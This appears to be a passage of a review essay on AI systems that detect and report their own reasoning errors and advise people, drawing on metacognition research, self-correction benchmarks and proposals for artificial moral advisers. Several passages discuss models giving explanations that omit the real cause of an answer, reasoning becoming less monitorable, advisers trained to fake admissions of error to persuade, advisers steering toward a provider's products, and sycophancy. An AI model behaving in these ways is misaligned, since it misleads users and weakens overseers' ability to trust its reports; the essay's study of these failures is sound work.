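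The message recommends an option and explains how M1 probably went wrong, which may prompt M1 to check its own reasoning, as the instructor's remark did for the robot. M3 can also criticise M1's arguments, for instance by pointing out that M1 doesn't mention a norm in any of them, and M1 could then reply. In a version of the paper posted for open review in December 2022, Kennedy mentions "dialogue games", which model decisions as an argument between agents. Teachers have also used these games to encourage critical thinking.

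### From self-correction to good advice

An agent that corrects its own mistakes will not necessarily be good at correcting other people's. Kennedy treats this as an open question and gives no formal argument for it, but the step from M2 to M3 seems to need four premises:

1. M0 is right.
2. The adviser shares the decision-maker's situation.
3. The adviser shares the decision-maker's biases closely enough to recognise them.
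4. The adviser's account of its own correction is true.

If all of these hold, the adviser has faced the same choice, started to make the same mistake, corrected it by a sound standard and truthfully explained how.

### Can anyone write down the right process?

A mistake in M0 affects every later model. M2 checks its own reasoning for differences from M0, so if M0 leaves out a question, M2 will not detect that its own reasoning leaves it out too. Whoever sets M0's norms therefore has great influence over the advice. M0 would be hard to write even if everyone agreed on the norms.

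Kennedy's agents would start out with explicit facts and rules, like the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Martin Takac (2023), who reviewed the paper, warns that they may inherit two problems from those systems. The first is a lack of common sense. People rarely write down what everybody knows, so a program that reasons only from the facts it has may miss, for example, that staff who lose a tenth of their pay still owe all of their rent. The second, the frame problem, is the difficulty of deciding which consequences matter. M0 requires the agent to consider everyone affected by the cuts, which certainly includes the night packers, and perhaps their families and the customers whose parcels will arrive late. An agent that follows up every consequence will never finish, so it needs a rule about what to ignore, and a bad rule could exclude the night packers again.

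The best option may also be missing from the list. Takac retells the story of a chief executive who needed to cut costs during the 2008 financial crisis. He made nobody redundant but asked all staff to take a month of unpaid leave, which saved enough to meet the target. If the 60 day-shift staff in the warehouse did the same, the company would save £120,000, compared with £144,000 a year from either of the manager's options. Kennedy allows for agents that generate their own options, but an M0 that only compares the options it is given would never suggest unpaid leave.

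### How much of the manager's situation must the adviser share?

In the simplest version of the plan, M3 experiences the same environment as M1. Kennedy leaves agents with different experiences for later research. A real adviser will usually know less than the manager about some things. For example, the manager may have heard that the warehouse's only night customer is about to leave. An adviser that has read the staff files but doesn't know this will recommend keeping six people on to pack that customer's parcels.

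Yet if the adviser could see only what the manager sees, it would not discover that the night team took a cut last year. The premise should therefore require the adviser to understand the choice she faces and know the important facts she knows, without limiting it to those facts.

The adviser should not share the manager's time pressure either. Laird and colleagues point out that an urgent task can prevent an agent from monitoring its own reasoning at all. They list other agents as a possible source of help, because those agents can notify it of its mistakes. A manager with ten minutes to prepare for a board meeting may have no time to review how she reached her decision, but software could read the staff files in those ten minutes.

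### Shared biases and shared blind spots

M3 can guess how M1 went wrong because M3 began reasoning the same way. Such a guess is less reliable when the decision-maker is a person. M4 would start with a single generic model of a biased person, with availability bias as the first bias included. But a manager who chooses redundancies may have been thinking about the night team all along. Robert West, another reviewer of the paper, notes that people with other priorities may not intend to act on their values. Takac thinks that people often do not want to see the gap between their values and their actions. If head office has ordered the manager to close the night shift, she gains little from being told that she forgot its workers. In April 2023 Kennedy replied to West that she would take the comments into account when revising the paper.

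An agent can also recognise a bias without having it. *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, a survey by Shakarian (2026), describes critique models, which often learn from examples of language models' errors and give feedback in ordinary language. Such a critic could point out what the manager had missed and object to the redundancies even if it had never favoured them, though it could not then truthfully say "I first preferred redundancy".

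If the adviser does share the manager's biases, it may also share her blind spots. M2 corrects itself in the warehouse because its meta level checks who was missing from the meeting. If the meta level assumed that the people at the meeting spoke for all the staff, it would find nothing wrong, and M3 would endorse the redundancies. The manager might then feel surer of her choice, although nobody had independently checked it. The design that Laird and colleagues propose may be especially prone to this, because it uses the same machinery for reasoning and monitoring.

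In her 2008 paper, Kennedy addressed a more general form of the problem. A meta level cannot independently monitor its own operation, and if its model of the object level is wrong, something else has to check that model. A further level added above it would have the same problem. She therefore proposed several meta levels that monitor one another as well as the object level. They need different models of the object level, because monitors with the same knowledge and methods would have no basis for reaching different conclusions. For example, one might check which rules the agent applied, while another checks how the contents of its short-term memory changed.

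In the warehouse, a monitor that checks memory could detect that the agent had only the day staff in memory when it carried out the step "consider the staff affected", and raise the alarm. A monitor that checks rules would only confirm that the agent had completed the step.

Kennedy tested mutual monitoring in a simple virtual world, where a vehicle had to collect treasure, avoid ditches and recharge its energy. The monitors first learned, in a protected setting, which patterns of rules normally went with each activity. Kennedy then introduced faults into the vehicle's software, including the parts that detected and repaired faults. When the pattern looked wrong and the vehicle's situation unexpectedly got worse, a monitor replaced the faulty part with a trusted backup. A version with three monitors and majority voting also worked, although Kennedy warns that large real-world systems would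 be much harder.

The experiments offer only limited support for using this method against bias. The faults were departures from how the software normally ran, but a bias present from the start would look normal to a monitor that learned by watching. To catch such a bias, the monitor needs an outside standard, such as M0, or a partner that learned from different experience.

Shakarian describes a similar approach with current AI. Researchers trained many models of different designs to do the same task, then worked out which disagreements indicated an error in the main model. But all the models learned from the same data, so anything missing from the data might be missing from every model. For an adviser, having different information may therefore matter more than having a different design.

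Detecting a mistake does not guarantee a better decision. Shakarian cites a proof that even a very accurate error detector may fail to improve a system's overall accuracy if the system corrects errors only by reclassifying them. A poor detector can still be useful in some systems. In one system based on language models, slightly more than half of the alarms were false, yet 87.7 per cent of the final answers were correct. False alarms may do little harm if another program handles them. But they take up a manager's time, and after enough of them she may ignore the adviser, as clinicians do when their software gives many pointless warnings.

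### Did the adviser really change its mind?

An adviser that says "I first preferred redundancy" needs a record of its earlier reasoning to know whether that is true. For M3, a log could show that it selected redundancy before it looked up the night team. An agent without such a record might say the same thing only because advisers often talk that way. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 36 designs for agents that keep records of their own processing. It finds promising results but no shared standards or benchmarks for comparing the designs. Only experiments can show how truthfully today's language models report on their own reasoning.

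The agent still has to turn a complete log into an account that the decision-maker can follow. Kennedy noted in 2008 that when an agent with several components describes itself, the word "I" can change meaning mid-sentence. In "I suspect that I made a mistake", the first "I" is the monitor, and the second is the part that carried out the task. The component that writes the account has to leave things out and can make mistakes, so Kennedy wants other components to monitor it too. Shakarian regards communication between agents about their internal states as a longer-term goal for the field, and M3's message depends on such communication.

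Oh and Gobet want monitoring to begin before the model starts on an answer. Recognising that decisions about cuts tend to overlook absent staff, an agent of this kind might look up the night team first and never favour redundancy. Its advice would be at least as good as M3's, but with no mistake of its own to admit, it would have to warn the manager about a common one instead.

The recommendation does not depend on the adviser's admission, since the night team lost its bonus last year either way and the manager can check this in the file. She can learn from the admission how she may have gone wrong, and it may also make the correction easier to accept. Training that rewards an adviser for winning approval could therefore teach it to claim mistakes it never made. That would be persuasion rather than advice, even if the recommendation were right.

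## Whether current models can detect and report their own biases

In the warehouse example, the adviser wrote that it had first preferred to make the night team redundant, then saw that it had left out everyone who wasn't at the meeting. A language model would need five abilities to write that message honestly. It would have to notice that something is wrong with its reasoning, find the faulty step, correct it, report truthfully what happened, and use what it has learned about itself to change its behavior. A model can have some of these abilities without the others.

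Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, logic and reading questions, because researchers can mark the answers, so it is only indirect evidence about bias. A manager can get every sum right and still forget the night team, and no answer key lists the people she should have considered. Models are probably worse at finding such omissions than at finding wrong sums.

### The early failures

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 became less accurate after checking their own answers, although many researchers by 2023 had hoped that checking would improve them. The models answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again, with no outside information about whether they were right. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 per cent after one review and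 89 per cent after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one review.

Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced those gains to the correct answers, which were used to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent, but anyone who already has the correct answers doesn't need the model. Having copies of a model criticise one another was no better than taking a majority vote. With nine responses per problem, a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83 per cent accuracy and a majority vote reached 88.2 per cent.

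Huang and colleagues concluded that models could not judge whether their own reasoning was right. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding a mistake separately from fixing it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and marked the first mistake in each faulty one. In one solution, the model dropped the word "hypochlorite" halfway through sorting. People with no special training agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, gave the right verdict on 52.9 per cent of the solutions. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was, its answers improved on all five tasks, so finding mistakes was the main obstacle.

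### Noticing that something is wrong

A model that can estimate its own reliability has at least a reason to look for mistakes. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tests this self-knowledge in 16 models from eight laboratories, at four levels. The first and lowest level tests whether a model can judge its accuracy within a single subject. The second tests whether that self-knowledge carries over to tasks that use the subject indirectly, and the third tests whether the model can predict its results on tasks that combine subjects. The fourth tests whether the model acts on its self-knowledge.

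The models could roughly predict which subjects they were good at, but not how they would do when a task combined two subjects. Every model's average confidence on such tasks was above 73 per cent, but none got more than 54 per cent right. This is a bad sign for AI advisers, because real decisions seldom involve only one subject. The warehouse manager's choice, for example, involves payroll arithmetic, employment rules and a judgement about fairness.

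Two of Wang's other measures are less informative than they look. The "MIRROR gap", which Wang treats as a sign of overconfidence, is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and its accuracy when it answers freely. It doesn't show which accuracy was higher, and it doesn't include a measure of confidence. Wang also gave the models 110 tasks with a flaw in the premise. Ten of the 16 models, including one with 3 billion parameters, flagged the flaw in all 110, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged none. But the score doesn't count false alarms, so a model that objected to every task would get a perfect score.

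*Reasoning Jury* (2026) looked at what newer models do when nobody asks them to check anything. Three open models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B) wrote solutions to that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a panel of models reviewed them step by step. In one set of 1,920 solutions, the panel flagged 8,711 steps and rated 3,681 of them fatal. The most common self-monitoring failure by far was reasoning at length from a false premise without ever correcting it, and this was nearly always fatal.

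The warehouse manager goes wrong in the same way. She assumes that the people at the meeting spoke for all the staff, and everything she concludes from that assumption can be logical. The judges on the panel are also language models, though, and may fail to notice premises they would have accepted themselves.

### Locating the mistake

Models have become better at finding mistakes since 2023, although the experiments differ too much to compare directly. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) still found that models struggled to locate mistakes in students' solutions, even when given a correct solution. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had more success by having models write their reasoning as separate thoughts. The model then names the first wrong thought, returns to just before it and continues. If the thought it names comes after the first mistake,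 that mistake stays in the reasoning it keeps.

In this format, models located their own first mistakes precisely, though smaller models more often picked a thought that came after the first mistake. The researchers checked these answers against the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini because they had no human marking. When the three disagreed, the researchers used the earliest mistake any of them named.

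Showing that an argument has failed is easier than finding the step that made it fail. In the warehouse example, the failure shows up when redundancy turns out to break the rule about second cuts. But the cause was earlier, when the manager based her list of arguments on a meeting the night team didn't attend. An adviser that points only to the broken rule will fix this decision, but she will probably make the next one the same way.

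*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) builds this distinction into its scoring by measuring both the share of sound solutions that a model accepts and the share of faulty solutions in which it names the first wrong step. The score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is low whenever either rate is low. A model that objects to every solution therefore scores zero, which it would not in Wang's test of flawed premises.

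The most recent evidence on a leading model comes from *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, searched for mistakes in other solutions written by language models. It saw the problem and the faulty solution but no answer key, and wrote a replacement for each wrong step it could repair. GPT-6.1 Sol then audited 48 of the places GPT-6 Astra had marked. It confirmed 42 as real mistakes and accepted 33 of the 42 replacements. Weighted to match all 3,197 marked places, the confirmation rate is about 90 per cent and the acceptance rate for replacements of confirmed mistakes is about 85 per cent.

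This task was easier than an adviser's usual job because GPT-6 Astra received only solutions with wrong final answers, so it never had to notice that something was wrong. The audit would not have found mistakes that GPT-6 Astra overlooked, and the auditor was another OpenAI model. Still, a tool that points to the right place nine times in ten would be useful to anyone who can check that place.

### When a second attempt helps

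A revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one, and the balance depends on how good the first answers were. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for it:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Here A is the share of answers that were right at first, R is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and H is the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision therefore raises accuracy only if A is below R / (R + H). Two of Zhang's results show how much this threshold matters.

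| | Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first (A) | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired (R) | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled (H) | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Revising pays if A is below | about 65% | about 87% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed its right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger model's rate, but its accuracy still improved far more because it had few right answers to lose. A good adviser is more like the larger model. The more often its first answers are right, the more right answers it could lose if it is routinely told to think again.

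Zhang tested 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. In a separate comparison on the reading questions, all five wordings of the request to revise lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, and firmer instructions to change the answer made more right answers wrong than they corrected. A decision-maker who keeps asking an adviser whether it is sure may therefore be making the advice worse.

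Another option is to revise selectively. Zhang trained small programs to predict, from features of the first answer, whether revising it would help. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent when it always revised, but reached 86 per cent when a program decided whether to revise. The approach failed with a different model on the cause-and-effect questions. Always revising raised that model's accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent, but the program blocked all of that gain. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

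The type of task matters at least as much as the model. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent models on tasks that included a logic puzzle in which the solver must find true or false values that satisfy every clause of a formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. When the models revised their answers to the puzzle, they corrected about two thirds of their errors and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97 to 100.

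On a set of expert-level questions, where checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing one, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6 per cent of the answers and changed 9.3 per cent from right to wrong. In Codenames, a game of one-word clues with no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99 per cent of turns, which slightly lowered its score.

An adviser can therefore check its own work usefully when the requirements are explicit, for example whether an option saves £12,000 a month or a dose is below the limit for weak kidneys. It has much less to check against when it judges whether a plan is fair. A written rule, such as the one about second cuts, helps because it turns part of that judgment into something the adviser can check.

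### The self-correction blind spot

Some models can recognise a mistake and still leave it in their own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) demonstrated this by placing identical mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one version of an example, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and states that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's reply is made to begin with the statement that the answer is 3. One model corrected the user and explained how addition works, but when the wrong answer appeared to be its own, it stopped without correcting it.

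Tsui defines a model's blind spot as the proportional drop in its success rate when a mistake appears as its own rather than the user's. A model that recovers from 80 per cent of the user's mistakes and 28 per cent of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65 per cent. The mistakes Tsui tested ranged from trivial sums to flawed steps in harder mathematics. The average blind spot was 64.5 per cent in 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

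The blind spot seems to come from training. People who write example answers for models tend to supply polished ones, so the training data rarely includes a mistake followed by a correction. In most of the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words that mark a change of course, such as "wait" or "however". In two sets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, and training one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning reduced it by 76 per cent. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some were slightly better at correcting their own mistakes than the user's.

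This is mostly good news for an adviser that reviews someone else's reasoning, because the decision-maker's mistakes are presented as someone else's, which is when models are more likely to correct them. A clinician who pastes in her own plan may get a sharper review than one who asks the model to write a plan and then check it. If the model did write the plan, the user can paste it into a new conversation, without the exchange that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this and predicts that it will avoid the blind spot, but does not measure whether it does. The benefit may be smaller for the leading models than for those in Tsui's main test, because the leading models now reason at length before they answer.

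The average also comes from mistakes that Tsui planted. When he took mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. Attributing a mistake to someone else does not give a model information it lacks, or make it check a premise it would have accepted anyway.

### Separating the monitor from the author

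Some designs give the checking to a separate part of the system. The example with the most detailed tests is MetaCrit, which Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Knowing When to Critique*. It uses a language model in four roles. The first answers the question. The second, the monitor, comments on whether the answer is sound but may not rewrite it. The third uses those comments to criticise and restructure the reasoning, and the fourth combines everything into a final answer. The monitor is in effect an adviser inside the system, since it affects the final answer only through how the other roles use its comments.

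Most of the tests used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored 70.4 per cent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 94.1 per cent with MetaCrit. Removing MetaCrit's monitor lowered the score to 75.3 per cent, and removing its critic lowered it to 76.6 per cent.

Hou and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of adding the words "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to the instructions of eight other methods. All eight got worse on TruthfulQA, and one fell from 75.9 to 18.2 per cent. Models that have to look for tricks while they write seem to find tricks that aren't there. A version of the design by Oh and Gobet, in which the model judges the difficulty of a task before it starts, scored only 51.8 per cent. This is a poor first result for the idea, though it comes from one implementation on one old model.

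The gain from MetaCrit is smaller with better models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.3 per cent without it and 98.8 per cent with it. On a second test, of counter-intuitive reasoning, MetaCrit beat the best competing method by one question out of 50. The paper also contradicts itself on whether the critic helps on a test of social stereotypes. The text says that removing the critic improves accuracy, but the table shows accuracy falling from 82.1 to 79.1 per cent.

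MetaCrit costs about $2 per thousand questions, five times as much as step-by-step reasoning, and takes about ten seconds per question. Few people who want advice about being made redundant would mind the price or the wait. A more serious limit is that the same model plays every role. Having the monitor check an answer written in another role should help with the blind spot, but it adds no new knowledge.

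### Reporting truthfully

Researchers have no ground truth for what happens inside a model, so they test its explanations by controlling the cause of its answer. They add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C, and see whether the model switches to C. If it does, the hint influenced the answer and a truthful explanation should mention it. In tests of this kind by Anthropic researchers in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually didn't mention the hint in its written reasoning, even when it had followed the hint.

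Tsui's example shows how an explanation can be true and still omit the cause. The model justified correcting the user by citing the rules of arithmetic. Those rules were the same under both labels, so they can't explain why it corrected one mistake and not the other. The difference depended on whose mistake it appeared to be, which the explanation leaves out.

A model can also reach a right answer through reasoning that doesn't support it. In one set of 300 logic problems in the collection by Tyen and colleagues, 294 of the solutions contained a mistake but only 255 had a wrong answer, so at least 39 had the right answer despite a mistake. The model may have reached some of these answers by luck, and in other cases the written steps may have had little to do with how it chose its answer, but a manager who read only the reasoning could not tell which.

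Newer models will not necessarily be easier to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that reading it reveals less about what the model is doing. A decision-maker can usually learn less than the developer's staff, because she sees a short explanation written for her and not the reasoning behind it.

Introspection tests measure whether a model can report directly on its internal activity. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) cites evidence that models' stated confidence is related to whether they are right, and that models can partly monitor or steer their internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic planted a concept in a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Even the best models named the concept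 in only a minority of trials. Models therefore have some access to their own workings, but far too little to support a statement such as "I first preferred redundancy because nobody had objected", where a log could confirm the preference but not the reason for it.

### Acting on self-knowledge

The highest level of MIRROR tests whether models use what they know about themselves. Wang set 597 tasks, each with two parts that needed different skills. In most versions of the test, a model could attempt each part alone, use a tool or pass it on for review. Wang counted a subject as weak for a model if the model's accuracy in it was below its own median. The confident failure rate is how often a model attempted a part in a weak subject alone and got it wrong.

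| What the model received | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 60.0% |
| Its own scores in each subject | 60.5% |
| Its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| Outside software that decides which parts it may attempt | 14.3% |

Information about their scores did not change the models' behavior. Wang concludes that outside controls will make AI agents safe and that better self-knowledge will not. Upreti and colleagues similarly interpret the result as monitoring without control. The table gives some support to a milder conclusion, since the instruction reduced failures by about nine points.

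The last row also overstates the benefit of outside control, because a part the software passes on never counts as a failure, whoever deals with it afterwards. When Wang assumed that the next person or system would be right half the time, as it was in a trial of 540 parts, overall success rose only from 37.3 to 47.5 per cent. Nearly four in ten of the parts the software passed on were ones the model would not have failed. Most of the models were open, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading commercial one, so the figures may not hold for the systems of late 2026.

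An adviser faces a choice similar to that of an agent carrying out tasks when it decides whether to recommend something, say it doesn't know, or send the question to someone else. If MIRROR's findings apply to advisers, telling one that it is unreliable on children's doses will not stop it from recommending a dose. A hospital would do better to have ordinary software send those questions to a pharmacist. The same weakness may help explain why executors ask their advisers for help too rarely.

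### Which abilities an adviser can be trusted with

Today, AI advisers most deserve trust when they locate mistakes in someone else's reasoning. That trust is justified when the adviser is one of the strongest models, the subject has checkable answers, and the decision-maker looks at the step the adviser flags. A report that finds no mistakes deserves much less trust, because the studies provide more evidence about whether flagged mistakes are real than about how many mistakes the models miss.

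An adviser can also be trusted to correct its own work against explicit requirements. Without them, a second attempt may make the work worse, and that risk grows as the adviser becomes more capable, so people should not routinely ask for one.

Current models cannot yet be relied on to notice a false premise unprompted. The decision-maker can compensate by asking about specific omissions, such as who a proposed cut would affect or who was missing from a meeting, because the model then doesn't have to detect on its own that something is wrong. Developers should build the limits on what an adviser may answer into the software around it.

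The adviser's account of its own reasoning deserves the least trust, because the decision-maker can rarely check it. Current models are therefore closer to matching Kennedy's M2, which corrects itself against a written process, than M3, which must also explain truthfully how it went wrong.

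## Whose interests and values the adviser serves

A model may be very good at finding flaws in a person's plan and still advise for somebody else's benefit. Suppose the warehouse manager who has to save £12,000 a month asks an adviser to help her make the night packers redundant. If the adviser serves her stated wishes, it drafts the redundancy letters. If it serves her considered values, the ones she would stand by on reflection, it reminds her that she believes in treating teams fairly and that the night team has already lost its bonus. If it applies an outside ethical standard, it points out what the packers would lose, even to a manager who doesn't care. If it serves its provider, the company that runs it, it suggests cutting the day staff's hours using the provider's rota software.

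Shorter hours may be both the fairest option and the one that sells software, so the manager may not be able to tell which aim is behind the adviser's recommendation. The difference shows only when the two aims favor different options, and by then she may have come to trust the adviser.

### The artificial moral adviser

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) is the best-known proposal for an adviser that works from the user's own values. Like Kennedy, Giubilini and Savulescu start from the gap between what people value and what they do. Someone who wants her paper cup recycled may not know what the cup is made of or where a bin's contents end up, so she often picks the wrong bin. The adviser would gather these facts and work out which option best meets the criteria the user gives it, and it can rank the other options.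 If she can't put her values into words, it asks what she thinks is right in various situations and works out rules from her answers.

The model for this adviser is Roderick Firth's "ideal observer" of 1952, an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in mind at once, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion and is always consistent. Giubilini and Savulescu keep the observer's impartiality and consistency but let the user supply the moral principles. The advice is therefore conditional on the user's principles, so a Catholic and a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much wellbeing they produce, could get different answers to the same question. Each could also use a version prepared by experts in their tradition.

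An adviser that accepted any principles would serve a cruel user as well as a kind one. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore add "moral filters", which a panel of experts would choose and no user could remove. The adviser might, for example, never recommend killing or stealing. They accept that it would be useless in the rare case where stealing is right, such as to save someone from starvation, but the user could still decide that case herself. They justify this small outside standard the way liberal societies justify their basic laws, on the grounds that people who disagree about morality still have to live together.

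Advice based on a user's stated values will sometimes surprise her. An adviser may tell a utilitarian that she ought to give half her income to charity. She might decide to give a third, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian after all. Philosophers call the result of adjusting principles and particular judgements to fit each other "reflective equilibrium". By prompting such adjustments, an adviser could bring a user closer to the values she would hold on reflection.

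The adviser would still have to start from the right values, though. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* objects that people's values change and that they often don't recognise the values they hold. A manager who ranked efficiency above fairness on a form may feel differently after meeting the night packers. Whoever writes down the criteria faces much the same difficulty as whoever wrote Kennedy's M0. *Limitations of Computational Morality* makes a deeper objection, that the idea assumes moral expertise exists and that machines could have it. This objection applies more to the filters than to the rest of the design, because most of the adviser's work is factual, such as finding out where a bin's contents go, and requires no moral expertise.

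Giubilini and Savulescu reject moral relativism and also hope that the adviser will gradually lead people towards more objective moral codes, acting as an adviser and "perhaps even persuader". This hope fits badly with respect for the user's values. If the adviser chose its words to bring about that change, it would no longer meet the definition of an adviser, even if the moral code it promoted were very good.

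### An outside standard

Developers could build a system on the correct moral theory instead of the user's values. Lara and Deckers (2019) use the term "exhaustive enhancement" for cases where people leave their moral decisions to such a machine and do as it says. They argue against it at length in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*.

Their most practical objection is that people don't agree on the theory. They cite the Moral Machine project, which asked over two million people from more than two hundred countries what a driverless car should do when it can't avoid harming someone, and found that the answers varied significantly between cultural traditions. A fixed standard would also stop moral progress. A machine built on the common opinions of the nineteenth century would have applied that century's views on slavery and the role of women, and today's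 common opinions presumably contain mistakes too. People who always deferred to the machine would lose the practice that makes them good at moral reasoning.

Lara and Deckers also argue that a computer can't respond to new moral facts. They imagine a man called Geoff, who likes mussels and finds unknown animals on a beach that look just like them. As he is about to drop them into boiling water, the animals say "cook me". Geoff might be so struck by this that he stops, while a computer would go on treating them as mussels. That prediction now looks wrong, because a current language model that read this story would very probably advise Geoff to stop. The claim that such a model feels nothing for the animals may still be true, but its warning can be useful to Geoff anyway.

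Most of these objections concern a machine that people must obey or obey out of habit. They are much weaker against an adviser that the user can refuse, especially if she consults others. They regain some force if hundreds of millions of people take moral advice from the same few models.

### The Socratic alternative

Lara and Deckers think the artificial moral adviser does not go far enough either, because it leaves the user so little to do. She supplies her values and accepts or rejects an answer. She needn't understand how the answer follows from her values, so if the software broke down, she might decide no better than before she used it. She would also have little reason to question her values, since the recommendations based on them would seem to come from a reliable machine.

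One proposed adviser is modelled on Socrates, who questioned other people's definitions and offered none of his own. The user gives the first answer and makes the final decision. In between, the adviser checks her facts, points out words she is using in two senses, looks for gaps in her argument, and tells her how her view compares with the main positions in ethics and with common opinion. It may also warn her that she is short of sleep or hasn't eaten. Once she has decided, it can help her work out how to act on her decision.

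Earlier teaching software had done something similar. One program presented the case of Dax Cowart, who suffered terrible burns in an accident and insisted on his right to stop the treatment imposed on him. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his lawyer and his doctor. The program periodically prompted them to say whether the doctors should let him die, then showed them material that might change their minds. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara later expanded the Socratic proposal into a conversational program called SocrAI.

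Such an adviser might ask the warehouse manager who was at the meeting where nobody objected to closing the night shift. Current models review other people's reasoning better than their own, though they may still miss the premise that most needs questioning.

The method is also less neutral than it looks. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that keep the adviser from favouring any ethical theory. But *AI Moral Enhancement* observes that when the adviser tests whether a judgement is ethically plausible, it introduces substantive moral content, even if it presents that content as neutral information. The adviser's choice of questions has a similar effect. An adviser that asks only about the night packers will tend to lead the manager to a different decision than one that asks only about the company's debts, though neither has recommended anything.

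Socratic questioning also takes time, so it makes more sense for decisions that are rare and important or that teach the user something she will need again. The artificial moral adviser is better suited to simple questions, such as which bin to put an empty cup in. Neither paper reports an experiment, so the case for both rests on argument.

### Which adviser people choose

A Socratic adviser will often challenge what the user was about to do, and people may not want that. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguished two ways an adviser can agree with a user. The adviser can recommend the decision that the user's values favour, and it can argue from those values.

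The 121 participants, from Britain and the United States, first filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. A participant who put kindness above achievement read the following replies.

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
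|---|---|---|
| Same decision, same values | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about her |
| Same decision, other values | Go to the party | It shows competence and builds your reputation |
| Other decision, same values | Stay at home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself |

Participants said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40 per cent of cases they chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, in 31 per cent the one that agreed with them on both, and in 29 per cent the one that shared only their decision.

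This looks like an appetite for friendly disagreement, with two caveats. First, two of the three advisers always recommended the same decision, so anyone who favoured that decision had two advisers to choose between. Together those two received 60 per cent of the choices, somewhat less than the two thirds expected by chance, so the preference is real but modest. Second, and more seriously, the researchers inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire. A kind person may still want to stay at home and finish her slides. If so, the adviser that supposedly disagreed with her was offering a caring reason for what she already wanted to do, which is closer to flattery than to criticism. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures people's values and not necessarily the decisions they would make.

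The participants next considered new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisers would say. They no longer preferred the dissenting adviser, and no adviser was clearly ahead. Twelve per cent refused any adviser when it would only be consulted, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for review and 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf. The tasks for consulting and acting were identical, so those two figures can be fairly compared, although all the choices were hypothetical. Evidently, an adviser that shares someone's values doesn't thereby have permission to act for her. People with stronger preferences between the competing values were more likely to refuse both consultation and drafting.

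### Advisers that flatter

Other experiments, in which people talked to a chatbot about their own lives, suggest that people like agreement rather more. Park and colleagues contrast their result with *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Sycophancy is an adviser's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

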